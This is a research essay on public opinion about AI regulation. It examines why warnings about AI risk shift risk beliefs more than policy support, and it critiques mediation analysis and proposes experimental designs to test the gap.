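| Probability before → after a warning | Expected benefit before → after | Supports the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 3% | 0.2 → 0.6 units | No → no |
| 4% → 6% | 0.8 → 1.2 units | No → yes |
| 10% → 20% | 2 → 4 units | Yes → yes |

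A rise of two percentage points in someone's risk estimate can change their answer even when a rise of ten points would not. It is not irrational to keep opposing the agency after one's estimate triples from 1% to 3%, or to support it at both 10% and 20%.

For a whole population, the change in support depends on how many people cross the threshold. Suppose that in a group of 1,000, 360 people put the risk at 1%, 40 at 4% and 600 at 10%, and that everyone's threshold is 5%. A warning that doubled every estimate would raise the average from 6.5% to 13%, but only the 40 people at 4% would change their minds. Support would rise from 60% to 64%. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would fail to detect that change more than half the time.

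The threshold also depends on how bad people think the harm would be. If the person in the example valued the loss at 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 5% to 0.05%. Many people who take extinction seriously may already be well above their threshold when a researcher shows them a warning. That would fit the Harvard event studied by Kestin and Soares, where 93% of respondents already agreed before the talk that the risk should be a global priority.

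In practice, thresholds for support vary between people and policies, so the effect of a warning should depend on which policies a study asks about. Most people already support policies that impose very small burdens, because the thresholds for those are low. Policies that impose very large burdens have thresholds that few people reach even after a warning. Support should move most for policies in between, where many people are close to their thresholds.

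The model has a weakness as an explanation of null results, because a researcher can always say afterwards that nobody was near the threshold. Researchers could test the model by asking people, before the warning, how likely the harm would have to be for them to support the policy, and then checking whether those who cross that point are the ones who switch. They could also use a graded scale. Someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 20% sees twice the benefit in the policy and might move from "support" to "strongly support". If answers on the graded scale don't change either, a threshold is a less convincing explanation.

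### How much room is left?

The expected change can be even smaller when support is already high, because fewer people are left to persuade (a ceiling effect). In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share wanting more had risen by six points since December 2025.

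At most 34% of people could therefore move to wanting more regulation. If a warning persuaded one in ten of them, support would rise by 3.4 points, and an experiment would need about 3,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If only 40% had wanted more regulation to begin with, the same rate of persuasion would raise support by six points, and about 1,070 people per group would be enough. The same rate of persuasion is therefore harder to detect when most people already agree.

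Much of this support comes from people who are not more anxious than hopeful about AI. In the same poll, 40% of people were more anxious than hopeful, so at least 26% of Americans wanted more regulation without being in that group. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation. A warning may therefore make a hopeful supporter of regulation anxious without changing their answer to the policy question.

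Experiments would have a better chance of detecting a change if they asked about priorities or particular institutions, where support has more room to rise. Only 21% of Americans placed AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, although this was three times the share in December 2025. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, compared with 48% who chose independent experts. Trust in an agency is different from support for creating one, but the broad agreement on more regulation does not extend to who should be in charge.

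Ceiling effects cannot explain every small change in support. In the environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, support for regulation had plenty of room to rise but changed far less than the belief did.

### What polls can tell us about pass-through

Polls suggest a much stronger link between belief and policy support than the illustrative 0.20. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 Americans. They measured perceived risk as average agreement with four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. They measured support for slowing AI development with three questions about regulation and public campaigns. Three more questions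 covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it and on sentient machines.

| Link with perceived risk | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Change in support, in SDs, for each SD of perceived risk, after accounting for other traits | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The other traits include age, gender, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. If 0.49 and 0.59 were the causal effects of perceived risk on support, a warning that raised perceived risk by 0.30 SD would raise support for a slowdown by 0.15 SD and for bans by 0.18 SD. To detect these effects with 80% power, an experiment would need about 730 people per group for a slowdown and 500 for bans. Whether null results on policy reflect small samples or a real gap between risk beliefs and policy support therefore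 depends on how much of the correlation is causal.

There are good reasons to think that much of the link between perceived risk and policy support isn't causal. A general distrust of technology may raise both, and this survey has some signs of that. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, the link between distrust of AI and support for a slowdown fell by half, which means that distrust and perceived risk partly account for the same differences in support. Controlling for trust removes one possible common cause, but the survey did not measure all the others. Support for a policy may also raise perceived risk, since someone who already wants a ban has a reason to rate the danger highly.

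Some of the correlation may come from how the questionnaire was worded. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both perceived risk and support for bans, because agreeing always raised the score on these measures. The slowdown measure partly offsets this tendency because it included a reversed statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". Support for a slowdown was also less strongly correlated with perceived risk than support for bans was. This may be because of the reversed statement, but bans may simply be more closely tied to fear. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for bias from using a single survey and found little reason for concern, but they do not consider the check conclusive. They also say their data cannot test cause and effect.

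Even if the whole correlation were causal, a warning about extinction might change only one of the index's four beliefs. A 0.30 SD rise in agreement with the extinction statement is about 0.61 points on its seven-point scale. If the other three answers stayed the same, the average of the four would rise by 0.15 points, or 0.09 SD. Support for a slowdown would then rise by 0.49 × 0.09 ≈ 0.05 SD, and an experiment would again need thousands of people per group to detect the effect. A warning that makes AI seem harmful in many ways should raise policy support more than one that raises a single belief by the same amount.

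The link between risk beliefs and policy support also depends on the policy. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans in April 2023 about a pause on some AI research and about a federal agency for AI like the FDA. People who worried more about AI, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely, were more supportive of a pause. Both links were weaker for the agency, and not robust. An estimated 70% of the population favoured an agency, but only 22% thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. At least 48% therefore supported an agency without holding that belief, and for many of them other concerns about AI must have been enough.

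*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a larger and more recent survey than AIMS, found a weaker link between risk beliefs and policy support. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On a seven-point scale of support for regulation, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. This estimate adjusts for country, age, education, income, trust and other traits. The difference is about 0.39 SD, but it compares two broad groups and does not measure the change in support for each SD of risk belief. It is about as large as the difference between people with high and low incomes, or between people over 65 and those under 35.

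The answers from people at the midpoint of the risk question are the clearest reason not to read these figures as the effect of risk beliefs on policy support. These people supported regulation 0.21 points less than people who saw AI as an opportunity. If the figures were causal, persuading an optimist to become neutral would lower their support for regulation, and then persuading them to become a pessimist would raise it by 0.85 points. More likely, people with little interest in AI chose the middle answer to both questions. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the risk question did not ask how probable any harm was.

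Experiments avoid many of these problems because random assignment creates the difference in belief. Dividing a warning's effect on policy support by its effect on belief gives a ratio, such as the one-fifth in the environmental experiment. But this ratio equals the pass-through only if the warning affected policy support solely through the measured belief.

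## What do mediation analyses show, and can they be trusted?

A warning about AI could change support for a policy by raising risk beliefs, making people angry with technology companies, or making the policy seem workable. Mediation analysis is the usual way to estimate how much each of these contributes to the effect. In studies of AI messages, these analyses suggest that fear and the belief that regulation would work both raise support for regulation. But the standard method is reliable only if nothing else influences both the belief or emotion being studied and support for the policy, and randomly assigning the message does not ensure that.

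### Two regressions and a product

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome. For example, a warning about AI may change support for policy by changing how risky people believe AI is. The traditional method, which the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, fits two regressions (equations that predict one variable from others). Treatment is coded as 1 for people who saw the warning and 0 for the control group.

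risk belief = constant + a × treatment

policy support = constant + b × risk belief + c × treatment

The first regression gives a, the effect of the warning on risk belief. The second gives b, the additional policy support associated with one extra unit of belief among people in the same group. The indirect effect is a × b, the direct effect is c, and the total effect is their sum.

Suppose a warning raises risk belief by 0.30 SD (a), each SD of risk belief is associated with 0.20 SD more policy support (b), and the warning's direct effect on support is 0.04 SD (c). The indirect effect, a × b, is then 0.06 SD and the total effect is 0.10 SD, so 60% of the effect runs through belief. Researchers usually find a confidence interval for a × b by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from their respondents and repeating the calculation in each.

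The two effects can also cancel out. If the same warning annoys people who feel manipulated, c might be −0.06 and the total effect zero. The experiment would show a rise in risk belief and no change in policy support, even though belief does influence support.

A gap between belief and support could therefore mean that belief has little influence on support, or that it has a strong influence that something else offsets. A campaigner would look for a different argument in the first case, but in the second would keep the argument and try to find out what had put people off. Mediation analysis is appealing largely because it appears to distinguish between these explanations.

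### What the analyses of AI messages found

Roniger's experiment compared a frightening, a hopeful and a mixed article about AI catastrophe. The analysis used the emotions readers said they had felt, how credible they found the article, and how effective they thought AI regulation would be.

| Outcome | Went with higher answers | Went with lower answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear, credibility of the article | |
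| Support for a federal agency | Fear, perceived efficacy of regulation, credibility of the article | |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear | Hope |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fear, hope | |

Some of these paths worked against each other. The fear article raised perceived risk mainly by frightening people, but they also found it less credible, which offset part of the effect. The hope article caused less fear, which was a disadvantage in raising support for the agency. Roniger attributes its strong showing there at least partly to readers' greater trust in the article and confidence that regulation would work, not to hopeful feelings.

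The most frightening article may have failed to win the most support for an agency by chance, so this explanation, though appealing, may be unnecessary. Credibility also cannot explain the clearer result, the rise in support over the control group, because that group had no article to rate.

Support could also increase perceived efficacy, rather than the other way around, since people who like the idea of an agency have a reason to say it would work. These results concern fear, which is a feeling rather than a belief about risk, so they do not show how much support changes when people revise their estimate of the danger.

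Mediation analysis has also helped explain why some stories cause more concern than others. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI risks such as deepfakes and chemical weapons. Stories about an individual victim raised concern more than stories that gave statistics, and the analysis attributed the difference to vividness. The experiment measured concern, so it does not show whether vivid stories raise policy support.

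Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, did connect perceived threat with a policy. In seven experiments, mostly with about 260 participants each, they told people in China that AI would replace a large share of human jobs, usually 58%, by 2033. One group then read a list of the industries that would lose jobs, while another read the same list with a percentage for each industry. Adding the percentages made the forecast less threatening, even in the fourth experiment, where the group that saw them read a slightly worse forecast of 59%.

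The table shows the effect of adding percentages, in points on the researchers' scales, and how much of that effect ran through the mediator. The shares follow from the reported averages.

| Experiment | Mediator | Outcome | Total effect | Indirect effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Perceived likelihood of AI unemployment | Perceived AI threat | −0.59 | −0.27 | 46% |
| 3 | Perceived likelihood | Perceived AI threat | −0.47 | −0.15 | 32% |
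| 4 | Perceived likelihood | Perceived AI threat | −0.46 | −0.08 | 17% |
| 5 | Perceived likelihood | Perceived AI threat | −0.39 | −0.12 | 31% |
| 6 | Perceived AI threat | Support for AI research | +0.57 | +0.13 | 23% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the percentages increased support for AI research by reducing perceived threat, but they estimate that reduced threat accounts for less than a quarter of the increase. The confidence interval for this indirect effect runs from 0.03 to 0.26 points, or about 5% to 46% of the total effect. More than half of the effect therefore came from something other than the threat they measured, and they do not identify what it was.

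The seventh experiment found no mediation by threat. Participants imagined advising a friend or relative about careers. Those who had seen percentages felt less threatened by AI and were more willing to recommend jobs with high exposure to it, such as insurance sales, but the analysis found no link between the two changes. One difference is that participants in the sixth experiment answered questions about threat before support for research, while those in the seventh answered questions about threat last. People who have just described AI as a threat may want their next answers to be consistent, which would strengthen the apparent link in the sixth experiment.

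Even if the mediation result is correct, it applies only to government support for AI research. Someone who feels less threatened by AI may become more supportive of funding it without becoming less supportive of regulating it.

Researchers also describe mediation in ordinary surveys, where the evidence is weaker still. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers as a network and found that views on whether current European Union rules go far enough largely mediated support for legal regulation. It also found that interest in AI and searching for information shaped awareness of the rules but did not lead directly to support. However, the study did not randomly assign any of these attitudes. People who say that existing rules are inadequate and that the law should require more may be expressing the same opinion twice, rather than holding one view because of the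 other.

### How distrust can look like backlash

Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike on average, but not people with high and low risk beliefs. Respondents' prior knowledge, politics and temperament affect how worried they are after reading the warning. The estimate of b compares these different people, so it has the same weakness as a correlation in an opinion poll.

A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that people differ in their general distrust of technology, U, which the survey does not measure. Distrust raises both risk belief and support for regulation:

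belief = 0.3 × treatment + U

support = 0.1 × belief + 0.3 × U

The warning raises belief by 0.3, and each unit of belief raises support by 0.1, so the true indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The warning influences support only through belief, which means it has no direct effect.

The researcher cannot see U, but the first equation implies that U = belief − 0.3 × treatment. Substituting this into the second equation gives the relationship that the regression will find:

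support = 0.1 × belief + 0.3 × (belief − 0.3 × treatment)

= 0.4 × belief − 0.09 × treatment

The regression makes belief look four times as influential as it is. It gives an indirect effect of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and a direct effect of −0.09, which looks like backlash against the warning.

The false backlash comes from comparing people in different groups who hold the same belief. Suppose two people both score 0.3 on risk belief, but only one read the warning. The one who read it has average distrust (U = 0) and reached 0.3 because of the warning. The other, in the control group, reached 0.3 without it and so must be more distrustful (U = 0.3). That distrust also makes the person in the control group more supportive of regulation, but the difference in support appears in the regression as a negative effect of the warning.

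The bias is smaller if belief also varies for reasons unrelated to support. The last column below assumes that half of the variation in belief within each group comes from distrust and half from such reasons.

| | True value | Regression when distrust explains all the variation in belief | Regression when distrust explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of belief on support (b) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
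| Indirect effect | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −0.09 | −0.045 |
| Total effect | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The total effect is correct in every column because it depends only on random assignment. A larger sample would not correct the other estimates. If distrust instead had no influence on support, belief had a true effect of 0.4, and the warning did cause a backlash of 0.09, every respondent would give the same answers, so no statistical test on these data could distinguish the two cases.

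In the example, the gap between risk beliefs and policy support exists because belief has little influence on support. Mediation analysis would instead make it seem that belief has a strong influence and that backlash hides most of it.

Other errors can bias the estimates in either direction. If survey questions measure belief poorly, b will usually be too small, and part of the true indirect effect will appear as a direct effect. The research methods blog Data Colada describes another problem that affects almost every published mediation analysis. Messages usually change several things at once, and the estimate for one mediator includes some of the influence of related mediators that the researcher left out. If a warning increased both risk belief and anger at AI companies, an analysis of belief alone would attribute some of the effect of anger to belief.

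### Can researchers defend the assumption?

In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), the political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha argued that mediation analyses are likely to be biased when researchers have not manipulated the mediator. They welcomed the move towards experiments that do manipulate it, but warned that these face problems that do not arise in estimating a treatment effect. They concluded that learning about mediators is much harder than psychologists tended to think.

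Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that researchers can estimate the average indirect effect under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that treatment is unrelated to how people would respond, which random assignment ensures. The second, which fails in the distrust example, is that the mediator is also as good as random among people who received the same treatment and share the same measured background traits.

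The second part is hard to avoid because the indirect effect involves a situation that never occurs. For someone who read a warning, it is the difference between two answers:

support(warning, belief after the warning) − support(warning, belief without the warning)

A survey can record the first answer. The second is what the same person would say after reading the warning if their risk belief were what it would have been without the warning. Nobody can observe this, so the researcher has to infer it from other people's answers.

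In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) explain that without the assumption, the range of indirect effects that fit the data from an ordinary experiment always includes zero when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no questions. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment alone whether a warning's effect through belief raised or lowered support.

They propose sensitivity analysis, which calculates how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn a result. It uses ρ, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome. If ρ is zero, the usual estimate holds. If an unmeasured trait raises both the mediator and the outcome, ρ is positive and the estimate is too high.

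They applied this to an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay on attitudes to immigration. A news story about the costs of immigration, with a picture of a Hispanic immigrant, made people 19.5 percentage points more likely to want less immigration. Under sequential ignorability, anxiety accounted for 10.5 of those points, or 54%. The indirect effect would lose statistical significance once ρ exceeded 0.34 and fall to zero if ρ were 0.43.

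The reanalysis also corrected the original researchers' mistake of multiplying a by b even though people answered in categories, which calls for a nonlinear model. The product was 0.347, which would be larger than the whole effect if it were a change in probability. Many questions about AI policy also have yes-or-no answers, so researchers need to compare predicted probabilities instead of just multiplying coefficients.

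The mediation result in Wu and colleagues' sixth experiment looks fragile by this standard. In a linear model, the value of ρ that removes the indirect effect equals the correlation between the mediator and the outcome within the treatment groups. Their reported figures imply a correlation of about −0.17 between perceived threat and support for AI research. An unmeasured trait that explained 17% of the variation in each could produce all of that correlation. A general dislike of technology could plausibly do this, since it would make AI seem more threatening and AI research less attractive.

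A higher threshold would be only partly reassuring. The threshold depends on the correlation between the mediator and the outcome, so strong confounding raises both the threshold and the bias. Researchers still have to judge which unmeasured traits are likely to matter and how much, because they can't determine this from the data.

This form of sensitivity analysis also covers only traits that people had before the treatment. In Roniger's experiment, the treatment changed how credible people found the articles, and people who find an article credible may become both more afraid and more supportive of regulation. Credibility would then confound the link between fear and support, but it is also a result of the treatment. Adding credibility to the regression does not solve the problem, because the indirect effect through fear includes fear that credibility caused.

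Few researchers who report mediation discuss these conditions at length. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) argue that poor causal modelling persists in psychology partly because journals expect every article to make a new claim about a psychological process. Wu and colleagues used PROCESS, a popular tool that makes it easy to estimate indirect effects with bootstrapped confidence intervals. Those intervals account for sampling error but not for confounding.

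### Designs that change the belief directly

The most obvious remedy is to run a separate experiment on each link in the causal chain. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, recommend this when a psychological process is easy to both manipulate and measure. One experiment would test whether a warning about AI raises risk belief. Another would change risk belief some other way, perhaps by showing some people high risk estimates from AI researchers, and test whether support for AI policy changes as a result.

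The second experiment must change only the belief in question. High estimates from researchers, for example, might also suggest that experts want regulation, which could itself raise support. Changing a belief without also making people afraid or more interested in AI is probably easier when the belief is about how many jobs AI will replace than when it is about extinction.

Even two perfect experiments can give the wrong answer if people respond differently. Imai and colleagues demonstrate this with a numerical example, which works as follows when applied to AI. Out of ten people:

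- The warning alarms three people, and alarm turns them from supporters of an agency into opponents.
- It calms one person who would otherwise be alarmed. Alarm would make this person an opponent too, so the warning keeps their support.
- It does not change how alarmed the other six are, but each of them would support the agency if alarmed and oppose it if not.

The warning increases the number of alarmed people by two. Alarming everyone instead of nobody would also add two supporters, since six people would join and four would leave. Separate experiments on each link would therefore find both positive. Yet through alarm, the warning loses three supporters and keeps one who would otherwise have left. Its indirect effect is a loss of two because the people whose feelings it changed were not the ones alarm would have won over.

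Combining the two manipulations in one study gives more information. In what Imai and colleagues call a parallel encouragement design, half the sample takes part in an ordinary experiment. The other half is also randomly split between treatment and control, but some people in each group then do a task intended to raise or lower the mediator, such as a writing exercise that makes them more or less anxious. This design accounts for confounding, but it is informative mainly about people whose anxiety responds to the task. It also assumes that the task affects policy views only through anxiety, but writing about a frightening event might also make people angry.

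Another approach holds the mediator constant. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose randomizing both the treatment and whether respondents receive information about the mediator. They illustrate the method with surveys about US Supreme Court nominees and about whether democracies avoid war with each other.

A study of AI could ask half of its respondents to assume a 10% chance of catastrophe. The figures below are invented and show support for a licensing agency.

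| | No probability given | Told to assume 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 60% | 64% |
| Read a warning | 66% | 66% |
| Effect of the warning | +6 points | +2 points |

The two-point effect is the controlled direct effect, which is the warning's effect when everyone has the same probability in mind. Fixing the probability removed four points of the original effect. This design alone cannot establish that those four points are the indirect effect, because they also include any interaction between the warning and the probability. An interaction would mean that the warning's effect depends on what probability people have in mind.

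This requires respondents to accept the stated probability and draw no other conclusions from it. They are more likely to do so in a hypothetical scenario than in a question about the actual future. A sceptic can imagine a world with a 10% chance of catastrophe, but if told that 10% is the true figure, the same person may keep their own estimate and trust the survey less.

The remaining approach uses randomly assigned information as an instrument, a source of variation in belief that is unrelated to people's existing attitudes. In the simplest case, the estimated effect of belief on policy support is the information's effect on support divided by its effect on belief. In the distrust example, this gives 0.03 ÷ 0.3 = 0.1, which is the true effect. The regression got this wrong because it compared trusting people with distrustful ones, and this method does not make that comparison.

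The ratio is wrong if the information also affects support in other ways. If these other effects added 0.02 to support, the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.17, which is two-thirds too high. The ratio can also be wrong if the information strengthens the belief in some people and weakens it in others, unless the belief has the same effect on everyone's support.

This simple version assumes no direct effect, so it cannot test for one. Imai and colleagues recommend assigning the treatment and the instrument separately. In an AI study, some people would read a warning, and some, chosen independently, would see an expert estimate of the risk. If the estimate raised belief by 0.2 and support by 0.02, b would be 0.1. Multiplying b by the warning's effect on belief gives the warning's indirect effect, and subtracting that from its total effect gives its direct effect. The method still assumes that the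 expert estimate affects support only through belief.

An instrumental-variable analysis still needs a large sample. With 600 people per group and a warning that raises risk belief by 0.30 SD, the standard error of the estimated pass-through is about 0.058 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.19. The 95% confidence interval would extend nearly 0.4 on either side of the estimate, so the experiment could barely distinguish a pass-through of 0.1 from the 0.49 suggested by the AIMS poll on slowing AI development. Ordinary mediation analysis gives much narrower intervals, but only because it uses the differences between people that bias its estimates.

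Comparing subgroups takes fewer resources and avoids measuring the mediator after treatment. If a warning raises support mainly among people with a trait that should make them respond to fear, fear may be the mechanism. But this follows only if any effect of the warning that doesn't work through fear is the same in every subgroup. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar-looking comparison, using choices between forms of regulation. People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety over regulation aimed at innovation. Their risk perceptions mattered less for their views on who should regulate AI and whether regulation should be national or international. These results suggest policies on which an experiment might find an effect, but they are not evidence of mediation, because the researchers did not assign risk perceptions at random.

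Experiments on AI have used parts of these designs. Golin and Rauh showed workers job-risk figures, which could have served as an instrument if the outcomes had included a second estimate of that risk. Bottan and Preuss planned a design that separates the effect of an argument about job loss from the effect of attention to AI, but it does not isolate a particular belief about risk.

The environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues meets most of the requirements for an instrumental-variable analysis, because it randomly assigned messages and then measured both belief and policy support. Having two messages also allows a partial check on whether they affected support only through belief about AI's environmental impact. If they did, and belief mattered equally in both directions, both messages should change support by the same amount per point of change in belief. For regulation, the ratios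 are close, at about 0.20 for the positive message and 0.18 for the negative one. For subsidies, they are 0.75 and 0.21. Sampling error may account for some of that difference, but the positive message probably also raised support for subsidies directly, by suggesting why they might work.

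## Why might someone who fears AI more not want more regulation?

Whether a policy seems worth its drawbacks depends on both how likely the harm is and how much of the risk the policy would remove. Most warnings about AI are meant to change only people's estimate of how likely the harm is. Even a very frightened person has no reason to support a licensing agency they think would be useless. Someone who thinks the agency would work but have serious drawbacks may need to be more alarmed than a news article can make them.

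People may also see the harm but not think anyone has done wrong, believe existing rules are enough, or avoid thinking about the subject.

Any explanation of the gap has to account for why a warning that makes people more afraid does not also make them more supportive of regulation. Pointing to people who dislike regulation is not enough, because random assignment puts about as many of them in the control group as in the treatment group. They lower support in both groups and leave the treatment effect unchanged.

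### Whether the policy would work

Perceived efficacy has the most developed theory behind it. In the early 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening health messages change some people's behaviour and not others'. According to the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message; otherwise they judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

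Frightened people respond differently depending on whether they believe they can do something about the threat. A smoker who fears cancer and believes a clinic can help will probably try the clinic, a response Witte called danger control. A smoker who is just as afraid but sees no way of quitting will try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated, which Witte called fear control. Witte's model therefore predicts that a frightening message with no credible remedy can raise fear and achieve nothing else.

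The model is harder to apply to policies because nobody can pause AI development alone, the way a smoker can quit. Efficacy therefore covers both whether the policy would reduce the risk if government adopted it and whether ordinary people can get government to adopt it. Doubts about the policy itself should lower stated support. Doubts about ordinary people's influence should matter more for petitions and protests, since people can easily tell a researcher they favour a policy they think will never be adopted.

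The theory's predictions for a pause and an agency depend on how effective people think each would be. Suppose someone rates the harm from an AI catastrophe at 100 units. They think a pause would halve the risk but do 10 units of harm itself. They expect AI companies to outmaneuver an agency, so they think it would cut the risk by 1% and do one unit of harm.

| Policy | Share of risk removed | Cost | Break-even probability |
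|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50% | 10 units | 10 ÷ (0.50 × 100) = 20% |
| Agency, before an explanation of how it would work | 1% | 1 unit | 1 ÷ (0.01 × 100) = 100% |
| Agency, after a convincing explanation | 20% | 1 unit | 1 ÷ (0.20 × 100) = 5% |

If a warning raised this person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, they would support the pause but still not the agency. An explanation of how the agency could block dangerous systems would persuade them to support it, even if they became no more afraid. This is consistent with Roniger's finding that people who believed regulation would be effective were more likely to support an agency, but not a pause.

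Other people may see a pause as useless. In Engagious focus groups in July and August 2026, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They seem to have objected to a rule that only one side would follow, so they might well answer differently about a national pause than about an international one.

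The closest thing to an experimental test concerns automation and government in general. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) surveyed 2,977 Americans. All of them read a short news-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workforce. One group's article gave no reason for the layoffs, while a second group's said that machines would replace the workers. A third group read the same article as the second, but first guessed how the United States ranked in the World Bank's comparison of government effectiveness and then learned that it was among the best.

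The ranking did improve people's opinion of government. The share who agreed that government often does a better job than people give it credit for was about eight percentage points higher in the third group than in the second. But support for retraining and financial help for displaced workers was slightly lower, by about 0.05 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among people whose article gave no reason for the layoffs, those who considered government very efficient were more supportive of all six policies in the survey, from retraining to tariffs. A poll with this result would have suggested that believing government is efficient increases support for these policies, but the experiment did not show that it does. Either the correlation is not causal, or the experiment was too weak to detect the effect.

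It was probably too weak. If convincing someone that government works raised their support for a policy by 0.5 SD, convincing 8% of people would raise the average by only 0.04 SD. People can also think well of government in general without believing that a particular policy would succeed. A better test for AI would randomly vary both whether people read a warning and whether they read an explanation of how an agency would reduce the danger. If the fear-appeal theory is right, the warning should raise support for the agency more among people who also read the explanation.

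### Distrust of the regulator

Someone may think that competent, honest regulators could control AI but that the government would not hire them. More fear would then make this person want protection, but not from the government. If such distrust explains why fear often fails to raise support for regulation, warnings should raise support mainly among people who trust the government, and should raise it more for rules that leave officials little discretion than for regulation in general.

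In focus groups run by Engagious, conservatives who heard messages about AI's present and future risks were grudgingly willing to accept regulation. But they mistrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". These measures included safety tests, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Liberals liked the specific measures too, although some expected companies to break the rules or government to enforce them incompetently.

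If conservatives elsewhere think the same way, a warning could appear to have no effect on their policy views when a survey asks about "more regulation", but show an effect when it asks about incident reports. Researchers could test this at little cost by giving people the same warning and randomly varying the wording of the policy question.

Focus groups are useful for finding reasons to test, but they produce poor estimates because participants hear one another's opinions and may not give their actual reasons. Engagious did not name a sponsor in its memo, which is a drawback because the memo recommends a message for promoting safety rules.

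The same groups also give reason to doubt that distrust is the main obstacle. In the July round, participants supported all six proposed measures despite their distrust. They did so whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, so fear does not seem to have been the reason for their support.

Ladreit tested whether trust in government changes how people respond to an article reporting that machines had caused layoffs. If distrust holds people back from supporting policy, the article should have raised support more among those who trust the federal government most of the time. Instead, its effect was about 0.10 SD smaller among them, both on support for helping workers and on support for taxing and regulating firms. Neither difference was significant, but the confidence intervals rule out an effect more than about 0.07 SD larger among trusting people.

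This is moderately good evidence that distrust doesn't explain why warnings about job loss fail to raise support for regulation. Its main weakness is that the article only slightly changed beliefs about automation, so there was little new concern that distrust could have kept from turning into support. Trust was associated with support for regulating and taxing firms in the group whose article gave no cause. Distrust may therefore explain why some people oppose regulation without explaining why a warning fails to change their minds.

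### Fairness and blame

People may want government to intervene when someone has been treated unfairly, but accept losses that seem to come from ordinary business or technical progress. If so, a message about lost jobs would raise fear without raising support for policy unless it also persuaded people that the losses were unjust. A message that blames someone for the losses should therefore raise support more than one that only predicts them.

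Ladreit offers two reasons why the news about machines did not change policy preferences. First, people who read about workers losing their jobs to machines did not think this was more unfair than people who read about unexplained layoffs did. They were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to say that firms are justified in replacing people with machines, from a base of 35.7%. Second, the article did not make people feel that their own jobs were at risk.

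| Outcome | Effect of learning that machines caused the layoffs |
|---|---|
| Belief that technology is good for American jobs | −0.08 SD |
| Belief that technology is good for one's own job | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Support for retraining and financial help | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Support for taxing and regulating firms | +0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Support for tariffs and limits on immigration | −0.03 SD (not significant) |

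The experiment is weak evidence of the gap between fear and policy support that fairness is supposed to explain. Beliefs about American jobs changed by only 0.08 SD, and the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a change that small in policy support. Both groups had also read that a fifth of a company's workers were losing their jobs, and about three-quarters of the people who got no explanation for the losses already supported retraining and financial help. The comparison therefore shows how people respond to the cause of job losses, but not how they respond to the losses themselves.

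The question about whether firms are justified is also partly about policy, because people had to choose between saying that they are and saying that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines. The 4.2-point increase therefore means that fewer people chose limits after reading about automation, a small shift in policy views toward less restriction.

People who already considered economic inequality unfair did not respond differently to the article either. If a sense of injustice turns concern into demand for policy, it should have done so in this group.

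People who fear AI could also support the wrong policy if they blame the wrong cause for job losses. Among participants whose article gave no cause for the layoffs, those who said a robot had once taken their job were 0.42 SD more supportive of restricting immigration than others. Among participants who read that machines caused the layoffs, the difference was 0.16 SD. Ladreit takes this as evidence that some people blame foreigners for jobs they lost to automation, and stop when they learn the real cause. But the two differences are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, so the drop could be due to chance.

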